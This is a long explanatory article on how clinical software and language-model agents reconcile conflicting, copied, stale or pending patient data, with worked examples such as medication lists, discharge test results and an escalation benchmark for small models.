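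An error becomes harder to spot once other entries repeat it. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time about whether a patient takes a certain drug, and the doctor starts with no idea either way. If $n$ independent sources all report that the patient takes it, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.9^n+0.1^n}$$

The probability is 90% for one source and 99.9% for three independent sources. But if the later entries are copies of the first, it stays at 90%, however many there are. A doctor who reads three notes that mention warfarin usually can't tell whether they are independent or copied.

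Software can search for identical passages in pasted notes and show that they come from one original. This may not work for notes drafted by AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and writes a note for the clinician to correct and sign. The software can mishear a drug's name or omit the patient's remark that they stopped taking it. If it also draws on the existing medication list, it can repeat an error from the list in new wording, with a new date and a clinician's signature. A search for identical text would miss the repetition, and a later reader would see what looks like a colleague's new observation.

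To prevent this, the software could label each statement in the draft with its source, such as "patient said this today" or "from the medication list". The labels would have to stay in the note after the clinician signs it, because clinicians can sign a note without checking every drug in it.

### Three rules for choosing an entry

Mrs. Halloran's case gave reasons to doubt the obvious rules a program could use to choose between conflicting entries. The VA incident is a harder test of those rules, because investigators later established which entries were right.

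**Choosing the newest entry** would have worked for prednisone if the software had received every entry, since the prescription from Columbus was the most recent. But the data that reached the old system didn't include that prescription, and the newest entry there was a course that had apparently ended. The rule also fails for the cancelled orders, because a nurse's accidental click came after the doctor's prescription. For the drug numbers, the result depends on which date the rule uses. The copy of the prescription reached the repository after the original, so a rule based on arrival time would choose the copy's number, which is wrong.

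**The designated source wins.** VA had in effect adopted this rule by using the repository for safety checks at old-system hospitals. The new system's own record would have been a better choice. It had the correct drug numbers and the current prednisone prescription, so this version of the rule does best of the three on the faults that VA found in 2023. It fails on the orders that were cancelled by accident, because those errors were in the new system itself. The repository may have had the correct status for some of those drugs, since the link did not reliably pass on that an order had ended.

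No single source at VA was therefore authoritative on every question about a patient's medicines. A hospital could choose a different source for each kind of fact, such as the pharmacy's records for what it dispensed and the doctor's order for what the patient should take. That would be an improvement, but somebody would have to revise the choices whenever a source developed a fault, and nobody at VA knew about the repository's fault for 29 months.

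**The majority wins.** By the fifth day of the prednisone patient's stay, the evidence looked like this:

| Source | Current prednisone? | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's review | No | Incomplete data from Columbus, and the patient |
| Nurse practitioner's review | No | The old system's record, and the patient |
| Admission orders | No | The nurse practitioner's review |
| Nurse's medication list | No | Presumably the admission orders |
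| Order on the patient's phone | Yes | The prescription from Columbus |
| Patient's own statement | Yes | The patient's knowledge of the illness |

A majority vote of the six sources would have gone four to two against a drug the patient couldn't safely do without. The four sources were wrong, and they were not independent, because they all reflected the same gap in the data and early interviews with a patient who had trouble remembering. Counting only independent sources would have helped, but the software would need a record of where each entry came from.

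Provenance would not have been enough to expose the fault in the drug numbers. A label on the wrong warfarin entry could have given the right patient, doctor, hospital and date, and the drug would still have been metformin. Exposing the fault would have required a label that listed each system the entry had passed through and a program that compared the copy with the original.

Under the "managed consistency" that Pissarra and Souza propose, software making such a comparison would keep both versions and show that they conflict, without having to decide which is right. If the old system had compared its data with the read-only viewer's, it could have alerted the nurse practitioner that one source listed prednisone as finished and the other listed a prescription from the previous month. A phone call to the spouse would probably have resolved the conflict on the first day.

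## When the patient's account contradicts the chart

The veteran who asked for prednisone was right, and the medication lists at the treatment program were wrong. Patients often know best what they take, but they also forget drugs, mix up names, and report taking pills they stopped months ago. Software that talks to patients needs a way to handle statements that don't match the chart. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Verily Health that keeps both the patient's account and the chart's.

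### Two memories

The system is meant to work alongside a chatbot, such as one that coaches people to exercise more. The chatbot's conversations can last for months, so it needs a memory. Ordinary memory software replaces an older fact with the user's latest statement. This works well for a step goal, but if a patient remarks that she isn't allergic to anything, it could erase a recorded peanut allergy.

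Pugh and colleagues store the patient's account separately from the chart. The narrative stream holds short, dated statements of what the patient has said. After each message, a language model works out what has changed and adds, updates or deletes statements. The clinical stream summarizes the patient's health record, including conditions, medicines, allergies and recent results. The software can read this summary but can't change it.

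A reconciliation engine, which is also a language model, then compares each new or altered statement with the clinical summary:

$$R_i = f_{rec}(m_i, M_C) = (d, E_c, s, \sigma, \psi)$$

Here $m_i$ is the statement and $M_C$ is the clinical stream. The result has five parts: whether there is a discrepancy ($d$), which entries it involves ($E_c$), its severity ($s$, rated low, medium or high), whether it puts the patient in immediate danger ($\sigma$), and a short explanation ($\psi$). Severity and danger are separate because a problem of medium severity, such as taking half the prescribed dose, can still cause acute harm.

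The engine sorts each statement into one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The chart supports the statement | She takes a drug that the chart lists as active |
| Contradiction | The chart conflicts with it | She denies an allergy that the chart lists |
| Gap | It matters medically and the chart lacks it | She takes a supplement that nobody recorded |
| No clinical relevance | It has no bearing on the chart | She wants to walk 5,000 steps a day |

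The line between a contradiction and a gap is not always clear. The engine's instructions treat a patient's denial of a diagnosed condition as a contradiction, but they treat the statement "my anemia resolved years ago" as a gap, even if the chart still lists anemia as active.

The engine is also supposed to consider the age of an entry, giving less weight to a two-year-old medication list but full weight to an allergy however old it is. This is a sensible default, for the reasons that applied to the old penicillin reaction. But the printed instructions include only the direction to "consider data freshness" and a note that older records may be stale. Allergies aren't mentioned there, so the distinction depends on the language model's existing medical knowledge.

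### A drug she stopped last month

Ms. Duarte, an invented patient, is 61 and has high blood pressure. Her chart lists amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, as active. On 20 May she texts her coaching chatbot that she stopped taking amlodipine last month because it made her ankles swell, and that walking has been easier since.

The extraction step should store something like "stopped amlodipine in April because of swollen ankles (reported 20 May)". The engine should then find the active prescription, report a contradiction and grade it as high. It did this in a similar test case, in which a patient had stopped lisinopril, another blood pressure drug, because of dizziness.

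Suppose the software let her message overwrite the chart. If she had confused two drugs and stopped a different one, the chart would be wrong. Even if she was right, the next doctor might not see that she had tried amlodipine and might prescribe it again. In *Using a Living Lab to Refine an Electronic Prescribing Workflow*, which collected the views of health professionals and patients, participants wanted information on discontinued drugs to stay available.

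Letting the chart overwrite her message could be worse. A doctor who found her blood pressure high would assume that amlodipine wasn't working well enough and might add a second drug. If she later went into hospital, the ward could give her both drugs, which might lower her blood pressure too far.

The chart shows what a doctor prescribed, and Ms. Duarte's message describes what she actually takes, so both can be true. They conflict only if software treats the medication list as a record of what she takes, and she is a better source for that than the chart.

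Someone should therefore ask her to read out the names on the boxes of the tablets she took this morning, and ask whether a clinician told her to stop amlodipine or she decided to herself. If a specialist stopped it in April, the entry is outdated and her family doctor can correct it. If she made the decision herself, the doctor needs to check her blood pressure and discuss an alternative. The chatbot shouldn't tell her to restart the drug, because a specialist may have had a good reason to stop it.

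The prescriber needs to know in either case, and if the prescriber cancels the drug, the pharmacy needs to know too. *CancelRx implementation* cites a 2012 study in which pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had stopped.

Pugh and colleagues' system only produces the discrepancy report, and whoever installs the system decides how to follow up. Pugh and colleagues suggest sending dangerous findings to the care team, having the chatbot ask about moderate ones, and saving minor ones for the next visit, but they didn't test this.

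### 243 invented discrepancies

The evaluation began with text messages between 26 real patients and their human coaches. The patients' charts weren't available, so the researchers used a program called Synthea to generate 50 to 100 fictitious charts for each patient and chose the best match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 243 more conversations, each containing a discrepancy with the chart. The severity and safety labels also came from this process, not from clinicians.

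The researchers first ran the engine, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on reference statements taken from each conversation, so that any errors would come from its judgement. They then ran it on the statements its own extraction step had produced.

| Discrepancies involving | Number | Found, reference statements | Found, extracted statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any entry | 243 | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| A safety-critical problem | 83 | 86.7% | 75.9% |
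| Medicines | 92 | 89.1% | 77.2% |
| Conditions | 121 | 86.0% | 74.4% |
| Allergies | 6 | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Test results and vital signs | 28 | 82.1% | 57.1% |
| Procedures | 32 | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| Care plans | 60 | 66.7% | 58.3% |

The perfect score for allergies is based on six cases, far too few to support the rule about old allergies. The safety-critical row also shows less than it seems to, because it counts every dangerous case in which the engine detected any discrepancy, even if it did not identify the danger.

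With reference statements, the engine found 84.0% of low-severity discrepancies, 83.1% of medium and 86.8% of high. It was much worse at grading their severity. Its grade matched the label for only 68 of the 205 discrepancies it found, whereas grading them all "low" would have matched 100. A language model also produced the labels, so some of the mismatches may be due to wrong labels. Either way, a hospital couldn't yet use these grades to decide which patients to call first.

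In the full run, the system missed 71 discrepancies. It had found 39 of these when given the reference statements, so the extraction step caused those 39 misses. In one of them, a patient whose chart listed a peanut allergy was considering a peanut butter protein bar and said she wasn't allergic to anything major. The extraction step stored only that she was considering a snack "like a protein bar", so the engine found nothing to check.

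The engine missed the other 32 in both runs. Pugh and colleagues reasonably call extraction the main bottleneck, but perfect extraction would still leave nearly half of the misses. Retrieval errors were unlikely because the engine received a short summary of the whole chart and didn't have to search for anything. A summary of a real record with many hundreds of entries might leave out the one that matters.

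The full system found fewer discrepancies with the newer GPT-5.4 (56.4%) than with GPT-4o, although the statements it stored with GPT-5.4 were more faithful to the conversations. The researchers think GPT-5.4 was more cautious about reporting discrepancies, and they prefer GPT-4o because a missed problem is riskier than a false alarm. They may be right, but the study can't show how many false alarms GPT-4o would cause, because the charts were invented. In the 432 real coaching sessions, GPT-4o reported no contradictions and roughly 190 gaps. A patient who mentioned her tablets could produce a gap simply because the chart Synthea generated for her didn't list any.

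The invented conversations also can't show how the system would handle a patient who says "the little white one" instead of "amlodipine". More importantly, there was no real patient whose drug use could be checked, so the test could measure whether the system noticed a disagreement but not whether the patient or the chart was right.

### How often patients and lists disagree

Clinicians already resolve such conflicts by hand through medication reconciliation, in which they build the best possible list of what a patient takes, compare it with the other lists and resolve the differences. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared the patient's, family doctor's and pharmacy's lists for 751 older Dutch patients who took many drugs, using data from 2010 to 2012. The lists differed in at least one way for 71.9% of patients.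 Drugs that patients took only as needed had more discrepancies than those with a fixed dose.

*Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* (Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports a US trial in which pharmacists interviewed 224 patients for up to an hour after a clinic visit. About 92% had at least one error on their medication list. The most common error, as with Ms. Duarte, was a listed drug that the patient said they no longer took, which affected roughly three in four patients.

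Blood tests can help show whether the patient or the chart is right. In *Medication adherence, medical record accuracy, and medication exposure in real-world patients*, Ryan, Morrison and colleagues (2017) tested leftover blood from 821 patients for 38 drugs and compared the results with the patients' charts. Of the drugs found in either the blood or the chart, 46% were in both, 30% were only in the chart and 23% were only in the blood. Several of the researchers worked for the laboratory that ran the tests.

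Some of these drugs leave the blood within hours, so a negative test doesn't prove that a patient has stopped taking them. Amlodipine gives better evidence because its level takes about 42 hours to fall by half. Of 84 patients whose charts listed amlodipine, the test found none in 21. In a second group of 151 patients, staff first went through the list with each person and removed drugs they no longer took. The test then failed to find amlodipine in only 2 of the 33 patients whose lists still included it. People who take their pills reliably were probably more likely to volunteer for this group, but the difference is large enough to suggest that asking patients helps.

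Patients' own medication lists are also incomplete. In *Medication Discrepancies and Regimen Complexity in Decompensated Cirrhosis*, patients with advanced liver disease named 298 drugs that the chart lacked, but didn't mention 119 that it contained. *How to Screen for Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Therapy* concludes that patients tend to overstate how faithfully they take their tablets. Few people have a reason to say they've stopped a drug when they haven't, so Ms. Duarte's message deserves more trust than a patient's claim to take a drug every day.

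Finding the errors doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects them. The US trial tested an app that let patients strike drugs off their list before a nurse reviewed it. Patients liked the app, but their lists were no more accurate than those of patients who got usual care. Across the clinics that used the app, patients struck off about 14,400 entries and staff removed only about 7,400, even though staff opened the app for more patients. Some of the entries may have belonged on the lists. However, staff found the app slow and awkward, and rated it 0.3 out of 10 on average. The trial also stopped early, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

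*Risk factors for clinically relevant deviations in patients' medication lists* describes a Dutch hospital where the patient and the professional each had a medication file, and a professional validated the patient's changes before they entered the hospital record. This seems a good model for a chatbot with two memories, provided that somebody has time to validate the changes.

*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) reviewed 94 studies published up to June 2024. Only two used AI to identify discrepancies between medication lists, and none resolved any. The review also reports mixed evidence on whether reconciliation by people keeps patients out of hospital.

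*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes AMREC, a newer voice agent that asks patients about each drug on their medication list and then about anything else they take. This should catch drugs that never come up in a chat about walking, but the patient has to spend time answering the questions. User testing has shown that AMREC can correct a list, but that is not yet evidence that it makes patients safer.

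### When someone plays down a serious problem

A system that readily accepts patients' accounts can also accept them when patients are wrong about the danger. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers ran 60 invented cases under 16 conditions each, including some in which someone minimised the symptoms. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. In an asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

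According to the study's abstract, which Medical Brief reprinted, family or friends playing down the problem shifted the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the effect was probably large, but its size is very uncertain. Patients who play down their own problems might influence the advice more or less than relatives and friends do.

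Keeping a separate clinical record gives some protection, because the patient can't talk the finding out of the chart. The engine could still underrate it. Pugh and colleagues' own example of a low-severity discrepancy is a condition that the patient reports as resolved, and they suggest leaving low-severity gaps until the next visit. That is probably fine for an old anemia. But one of their sample charts lists ischemic heart disease from 2018. If that patient told the chatbot that his heart trouble was years ago and he felt fine, the engine might discount the entry for its age and grade the matter as low. (It should react if he also planned intense exercise, which its instructions name as a danger with active heart disease.)

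A better rule would depend on what the patient can know. Ms. Duarte knows whether she swallowed a tablet or has chest pain, but she can't feel whether her blood pressure is normal. Software could therefore raise a concern on a patient's word alone, but require a measurement or a clinician's judgement to dismiss one. The drawback is that some false entries would stay in the chart longer. A patient wrongly diagnosed with diabetes, for example, would keep getting warnings until somebody repeated the blood test.

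The software may need to treat parts of the same message differently. If a patient says that she has stopped her blood thinner and feels fine, the software should take seriously that she has stopped, but it should not use her feeling fine to judge her risk of a stroke.

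## Test results still pending when a patient leaves hospital

Hospitals often send patients home before all their test results are back. Staff cannot get these results by asking the patient, as they can with a question about which tablets she took that morning. By the time a result arrives, the doctor who ordered the test may be off duty or working on another ward.

### What arrives after discharge

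The best-known count comes from *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (Roy et al., 2005), which followed 2,644 patients who left two academic hospitals between February and June 2004. After discharge, 2,033 results came back for 1,095 of them (41%). A physician who reviewed these results thought 191 (9.4%) might need action. The researchers sent the patients' doctors questionnaires about 155 of the 191 and got 105 replies. In 65 of these, the doctor hadn't known about the result. The doctors agreed that 24 of those 65 results needed action and that 8 were urgent.

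If the replies were typical, the 191 results included about 15 urgent ones that the doctor didn't know about, or one for every 180 patients discharged. The study could not show whether any of these patients came to harm.

The discharge summary, which the hospital writes for the patient's next doctor, should list pending tests. *Adequacy of Hospital Discharge Summaries in Documenting Tests with Pending Results* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2009) examined the summaries of 696 patients who had left with results outstanding. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, those summaries mentioned only 16% of the pending tests. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, family doctors asked for a short to-do list at the top of the summary that includes pending results and cultures.

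Newer record systems haven't stopped pending results from being missed. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a child at a US hospital who reported pain on urinating the night before going home. The doctor on duty ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew *E. coli*, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with sepsis and needed intensive care, but recovered fully.

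The researchers then surveyed 50 doctors at that hospital. Of 25 who had finished their basic specialist training, only three said it was always or often clear who should follow up a late result. Eleven had missed a result in the past year, and another eleven weren't sure whether they had. Only two of those who had missed one thought it had delayed the patient's care, but hospital doctors seldom see a patient again after discharge, so the others might not have heard about a delay.

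### An email for each late result

Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System*, describe an early attempt to fix this with software, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

1. A ward clerk enters the time when the patient leaves the bed, which starts the process.
2. The software looks up the senior hospital doctor in charge and the patient's family doctor.
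3. It puts every test with the status "pending", "received", "processing" or "preliminary" in a queue, apart from a few that the developers chose to suppress, such as blood gases.
4. Just after midnight each day, it checks the queue and emails newly final results to the hospital doctor, with a copy to the family doctor.

The developers made the senior doctor responsible because the person who orders a test is often a trainee who will soon hand the patient over. They had concluded from the failure of an earlier tool at the same hospital that software can help only after someone has settled who is responsible.

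In a trial of 441 patients published in 2014, researchers randomly assigned doctors to get the emails or not. Among hospital doctors who answered a survey, 76% of those who got the emails knew about the late results, compared with 38% of those who didn't. For family doctors, the figures were 57% and 33%. Hospital doctors who got the emails also knew about more of the results that needed action (16 of 27, compared with 8 of 28), but some of these answers came from the same doctors, and after accounting for this, the difference could be due to chance.

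Knowing about a result is only useful if the doctor acts on it. Dalal, Schaffer and Gershanik (2018), in *The impact of automated notification on follow-up of actionable tests*, looked for evidence of action in the patients' records. Even with automated emails, only about 60% of the results that needed action had documented follow-up, not significantly more than with usual care. The emails seemed to make doctors act sooner, after a median of 9 days instead of 14, but that is still a long delay for a patient with an untreated infection.

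The system also had gaps that newer systems should avoid. Family doctors outside the hospital's network, who looked after about 40% of its patients, got no email. A result that became final shortly after midnight waited almost a day for the next check. If the laboratory corrected a result after it was final, the software didn't send the correction.

A hospital can also give the job to someone with time for it, such as a pharmacist. *Impact of pharmacist-led microbiology result follow-up post-discharge* cites research in which about half of patients sent home from an emergency department on antibiotics needed a change of treatment once their culture results came back.

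Language models now draft discharge summaries, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well they keep track of pending results. The nearest evidence is on summaries as a whole. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs without knowing which version a doctor had written. They rated the model's summaries as about equally correct but less complete. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a London system in which GPT-4 also drafts the "plan and requested actions", where a pending culture would presumably belong. The developers set aside only nine hospital stays for the final test, far too few to measure how often GPT-4 omits a pending result. Listing pending tests doesn't require a language model, since the Boston software did it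 in 2010 by reading status codes.

### From order to final report

A "pending" result can be at any of several stages, and what software can safely display depends on the stage. The table follows a blood culture, a test in which the laboratory keeps blood in bottles of nutrient and watches for bacteria to grow. The patient, Mr. Farrow, goes home on Tuesday after a fever. He and the times are invented, but the codes come from HL7's list for diagnostic reports in FHIR.

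| Stage | Report status | What the software can display |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor orders the culture | No report yet, or "registered" | Ordered Monday 09:10, no sample recorded |
| A nurse takes the blood | "registered" | Blood taken Monday 09:40, no result yet |
| Nothing has grown after a day | "preliminary" | No growth so far, final result to follow |
| Bacteria start to grow | "preliminary" | Bacteria growing, type not yet known |
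| The laboratory identifies them | "final" | The bacterium, and which antibiotics work |
| The laboratory changes its final report | "amended" | The new result, the old one and the difference |
| A bottle breaks before testing | "cancelled" | No result will come; does he still need the test? |

FHIR stores the order and the sample separately from the report, so a report status of "registered" alone doesn't show whether anyone has taken the blood. "Preliminary" is more dangerously ambiguous because it can mean either "no growth so far" or "bacteria growing". Software that waits for "final", as the Boston system did, would delay the report of growth by another day or two. Laboratories normally phone a doctor about critical results, but Krishnasamy and colleagues point out that the lists of what counts as critical differ greatly.

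The code "partial" is broader than "preliminary" and can include unverified data. "Corrected" means that the laboratory fixed an error in a final report, and "appended" means that it added to the report without changing the existing content. According to the documentation of HAPI FHIR, a software library for the format, newer versions also have "modified", for a report that changed before it was final.

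HL7's code for a withdrawn report is "entered-in-error". HL7 warns that people may already have made decisions based on such a report, but also says that the code should be "cancelled" instead if any real-world activity has occurred. In other cases, "cancelled" means that the laboratory never started or finished the measurement. A program that assumes "cancelled" always means nobody saw a result could fail to reopen a decision based on one.

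### Why "not back yet" doesn't mean "normal"

A result can be late because the courier was slow or because the laboratory is repeating a test that gave a strange value, so a missing result is no reassurance about the patient. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that search patient records, includes a good example of how to report a missing result. In its sample answer about a magnesium level, the agent says that the records contain no result and adds that this does not show whether anyone did the test.

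In Vera Zúñiga's simulation of emergency patients, the troponin result wasn't available yet in 10% of cases, so asking the doctor for it couldn't help. He recommends that the system then assume the highest risk category still possible. This fallback causes some false alarms. When the simulated doctor was also unreliable, it put between 9.6% and 12.9% of patients in too high a category.

Logicians have a precise way to describe the mistake of reading "not back yet" as "normal". In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion. Nonmonotonic reasoning allows it. The standard example is a bird called Tweety: one concludes that Tweety flies, then learns that Tweety is a penguin and withdraws the conclusion. Paul, Ray and Saha (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Vagueness and Uncertainty*, represent belief in a statement as an interval between 0 (false) and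 1 (true). The interval [0, 1] means that nothing is known. There are two kinds of "not":

$$\neg[x_1,x_2]=[1-x_2,\;1-x_1]\qquad\qquad \text{not}\,[x_1,x_2]=[1-x_1,\;1-x_1]$$

Before any result arrives, the statement "Mr. Farrow has bacteria in his blood" has the interval [0, 1], meaning its truth is unknown. The first kind of "not" also gives [0, 1], so whether his blood is clean is equally unknown. The second kind gives [1, 1], because it is entirely true that nobody has shown any bacteria. Software that treats a pending result as normal mistakes this [1, 1] for proof that his blood is clean.

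The second kind is still useful, because doctors can't keep everyone in hospital until the last test is final. Suppose a rule recommends discharge if a patient is stable and nobody has shown bacteria, with a strength of [0.9, 1]. In Paul and colleagues' system, the strength of a conclusion is the product of the rule's strength and its conditions:

| Culture | Bacteria in the blood | "Nobody has shown bacteria" | Support for discharge |
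|---|---|---|---|
| Not back yet | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | [0.9, 1] |
| Growth, perhaps only contamination from the skin | [0.6, 1] | [0.4, 0.4] | [0.36, 0.4] |
| Definite infection | [1, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

If the culture comes back positive, one of the rule's conditions no longer holds, so the support disappears without anyone editing the rule. If the rule had used the first kind of "not" and required clean blood, the support before the result would have been [0, 1], and the software would have had no grounds to recommend anything. Designers have to decide which version each recommendation needs, and the stricter one seems right for decisions that are hard to reverse.

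### Reopening the advice

Withdrawing a conclusion is harder once someone has acted on it, and Mr. Farrow has already gone home. If the software suggested on Tuesday that he could leave without antibiotics, it needs to have stored that suggestion with the pending test. When bacteria grow on Wednesday, it can find the suggestion, mark it as withdrawn, and tell a doctor what has changed and what the patient was told. Without this link, the new result enters the record but Tuesday's advice is not withdrawn. The software should follow the same steps if the laboratory corrects a final report a week later.

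A negative result can matter too. If Mr. Farrow had gone home on antibiotics as a precaution, a negative final culture might be a reason to stop them.

Language models may be poor at this kind of revision. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate at several points how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they also gave the model its previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. All eight models they tested had a larger average error when given their earlier estimates, though for some the difference was under one percentage point.

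The researchers then raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% without changing the patient's data, and the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points. Good news also had less effect than bad news. A strong worsening in the patient's breathing raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while a matching improvement lowered it by 26. Part of this gap arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after the researchers corrected for that. Instructions to put the evidence first and not cling to the earlier answer didn't make the updating reliable.

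Even without its earlier estimates, Qwen3-8B was barely better than guessing at this task, with an area under the curve of 0.545, so a more capable model might revise its estimates more sensibly. Still, as a simple precaution, when a pending result arrives, the software can have the model reassess the record without giving it the old answer, and then show the doctor both assessments.

### Treat now or wait six hours

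Sometimes a doctor must act before the result exists. Suppose a woman has a fever, and a test that will show whether she has a serious bacterial infection takes six hours. (A blood culture would usually be too slow.) Let $p$ be the chance that she is infected, $D$ the harm that six hours' delay does to an infected patient, and $N$ the harm that six hours of antibiotics does to someone who didn't need them. Treating now is better when

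$$pD>(1-p)N,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{N}{N+D}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the delay causes 3 extra deaths per 100 infected patients, and the antibiotic causes 2 serious reactions per 100 uninfected ones. If a death counts as ten times as bad as a reaction, $D$ is 0.30 and $N$ is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.02/0.32, or about 6.3%.

If the chance of infection is 20%, then among 1,000 such patients, waiting causes 200 × 0.30 = 60 units of harm and treating causes 800 × 0.02 = 16, so the doctor should treat. If the chance is 5%, waiting causes 15 units and treating causes 19, so waiting is slightly better. Software that counts a pending result as normal in effect sets $p$ to zero, so it would always recommend waiting.

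This assumes that somebody reads the result after six hours and acts on it. Suppose one result in ten goes unread. When that happens, infected patients who were waiting for the result get no treatment, which causes 20 extra deaths per 100 patients instead of 3. Uninfected patients who started antibiotics take the whole course, which causes 5 reactions per 100 patients instead of 2.

| | Every result read on time | One in ten unread |
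|---|---|---|
| Harm of waiting, $D$ | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Harm of needless treatment, $N$ | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Treat now if the chance of infection is above | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Better choice at 5% | Wait | Treat now |

The right advice for the same patient therefore depends on how well the hospital follows up its results, and few decision support systems are likely to account for this. The threshold also depends on a value judgement about how much worse a death is than a reaction. If a death counts as fifty times as bad, the threshold falls to 1.3% even when every result is read.

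### Models that see results too early

Like the late discharge summaries described earlier, late results can make a prediction model look better in evaluations than it is on a ward. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist for these evaluations in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, though they haven't tried it on patient data. Developers following the checklist distinguish between when staff collected the sample, when the laboratory produced the result, and when clinicians could see it.

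A nurse took Mr. Farrow's blood at 09:40 on Monday. Suppose the laboratory identified the bacterium at 08:00 on Wednesday, and doctors could see the result at 08:20. Many datasets would record that result under the time the blood was taken, Monday 09:40. A developer who used such a dataset to have a model predict, as of noon on Monday, whether he would develop sepsis would be giving the model a result that no doctor could see for almost two more days.

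Corrected results cause a less obvious version of the same problem. Say a laboratory reports a dangerously high potassium of 6.8, then finds that the sample was damaged and corrects the value to 4.2. If the database keeps only the 4.2, the developer never learns that the model would have raised a false alarm on the first value. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to preserve each version of the record as clinicians saw it, which Pissarra and Souza's timestamps would make easier. Yang and colleagues also suggest running a model silently in the hospital that plans to use it, so that it receives test results with the same delays as the doctors do.

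Even when the times are right, a model can use the order itself as a clue, as with the lactate tests, without seeing any result early. The checklist treats this as a separate problem. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, a large maker of record systems. Its area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than guessing, once the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. An updated version declined much less, from a range of 0.82 to 0.92 to a range of 0.80 to 0.90, when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. A model that depends on such orders is mainly useful for ranking patients whom doctors already suspect of having an infection.

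## A test of all the defects in 400 simulated episodes

Most of the studies so far looked at one kind of defect, each in a different system, so they can't show whether software that handles an outdated entry well would also handle a contradiction. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested several defects on the same invented cases. Zheng, Yao and colleagues gave five small language models 400 short health care episodes and recorded each model's decisions.

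The design follows a protocol that the same group had published a month earlier, *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that ordinary tests can reward a fluent answer when the model should not have answered. For example, if a patient writes that her shortness of breath has worsened since a change of medicine, a model could score well by clearly explaining the possible causes, even though she needs somebody to call her. The protocol therefore scores the decision to escalate separately from the text. It included no data or results, and the 400 episodes put part of it into practice.

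### Forty scenarios in five versions

Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios, ten for each of four jobs: updating a clinical note, answering a question from a set of evidence, replying to a patient's message, and routing a call to a nurse line. One scenario involves changing a blood thinner's dose after a high INR, and another is a call about chest pain on exertion. Each scenario has five versions, each worded two ways, for a total of 400 episodes.

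The table shows the five versions for a patient who wants more levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone tablet. The stale and conflict examples are invented to match the researchers' definitions.

| Version | What changes | Example | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | A routine request that states the dose | Answer |
| Missing | A fact the decision needs is gone | The request doesn't state the dose | Ask |
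| Stale | An outdated summary appears after the update | A summary repeats last year's dose below the new one | Answer |
| Conflict | Sources disagree, or the patient plays down a worrying finding | She feels fine, but a blood test shows far too much thyroid hormone | Escalate |
| Late risk | A warning sign arrives after the request | She adds that she has palpitations, a tremor and weight loss | Escalate |

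The model reads the episode as a transcript and must choose one of four actions: answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. It also states its confidence from 0 to 1 and gives a short reason.

The late-risk version is the closest to pending information, but only roughly. The warning has already arrived when the model chooses, so the episode tests whether the model takes account of a late warning, not what it would do while a laboratory result is still pending.

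The researchers set aside 80 episodes for tuning and tested the models on the other 320. Escalation was the expected action in 100 of these, none of them in the version with missing information.

### Results by model and version

Each model ran with two sets of instructions. The plain set only defined the four actions. The other added a checklist for finding missing, stale and conflicting information and signs of risk, including late ones. It also included a statement that a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one. The table gives the results with the checklist. The first five columns of figures show how often the model chose an acceptable action, and the last shows how many of the 100 expected escalations it missed.

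| Model | Clean | Missing | Stale | Conflict | Late risk | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% |

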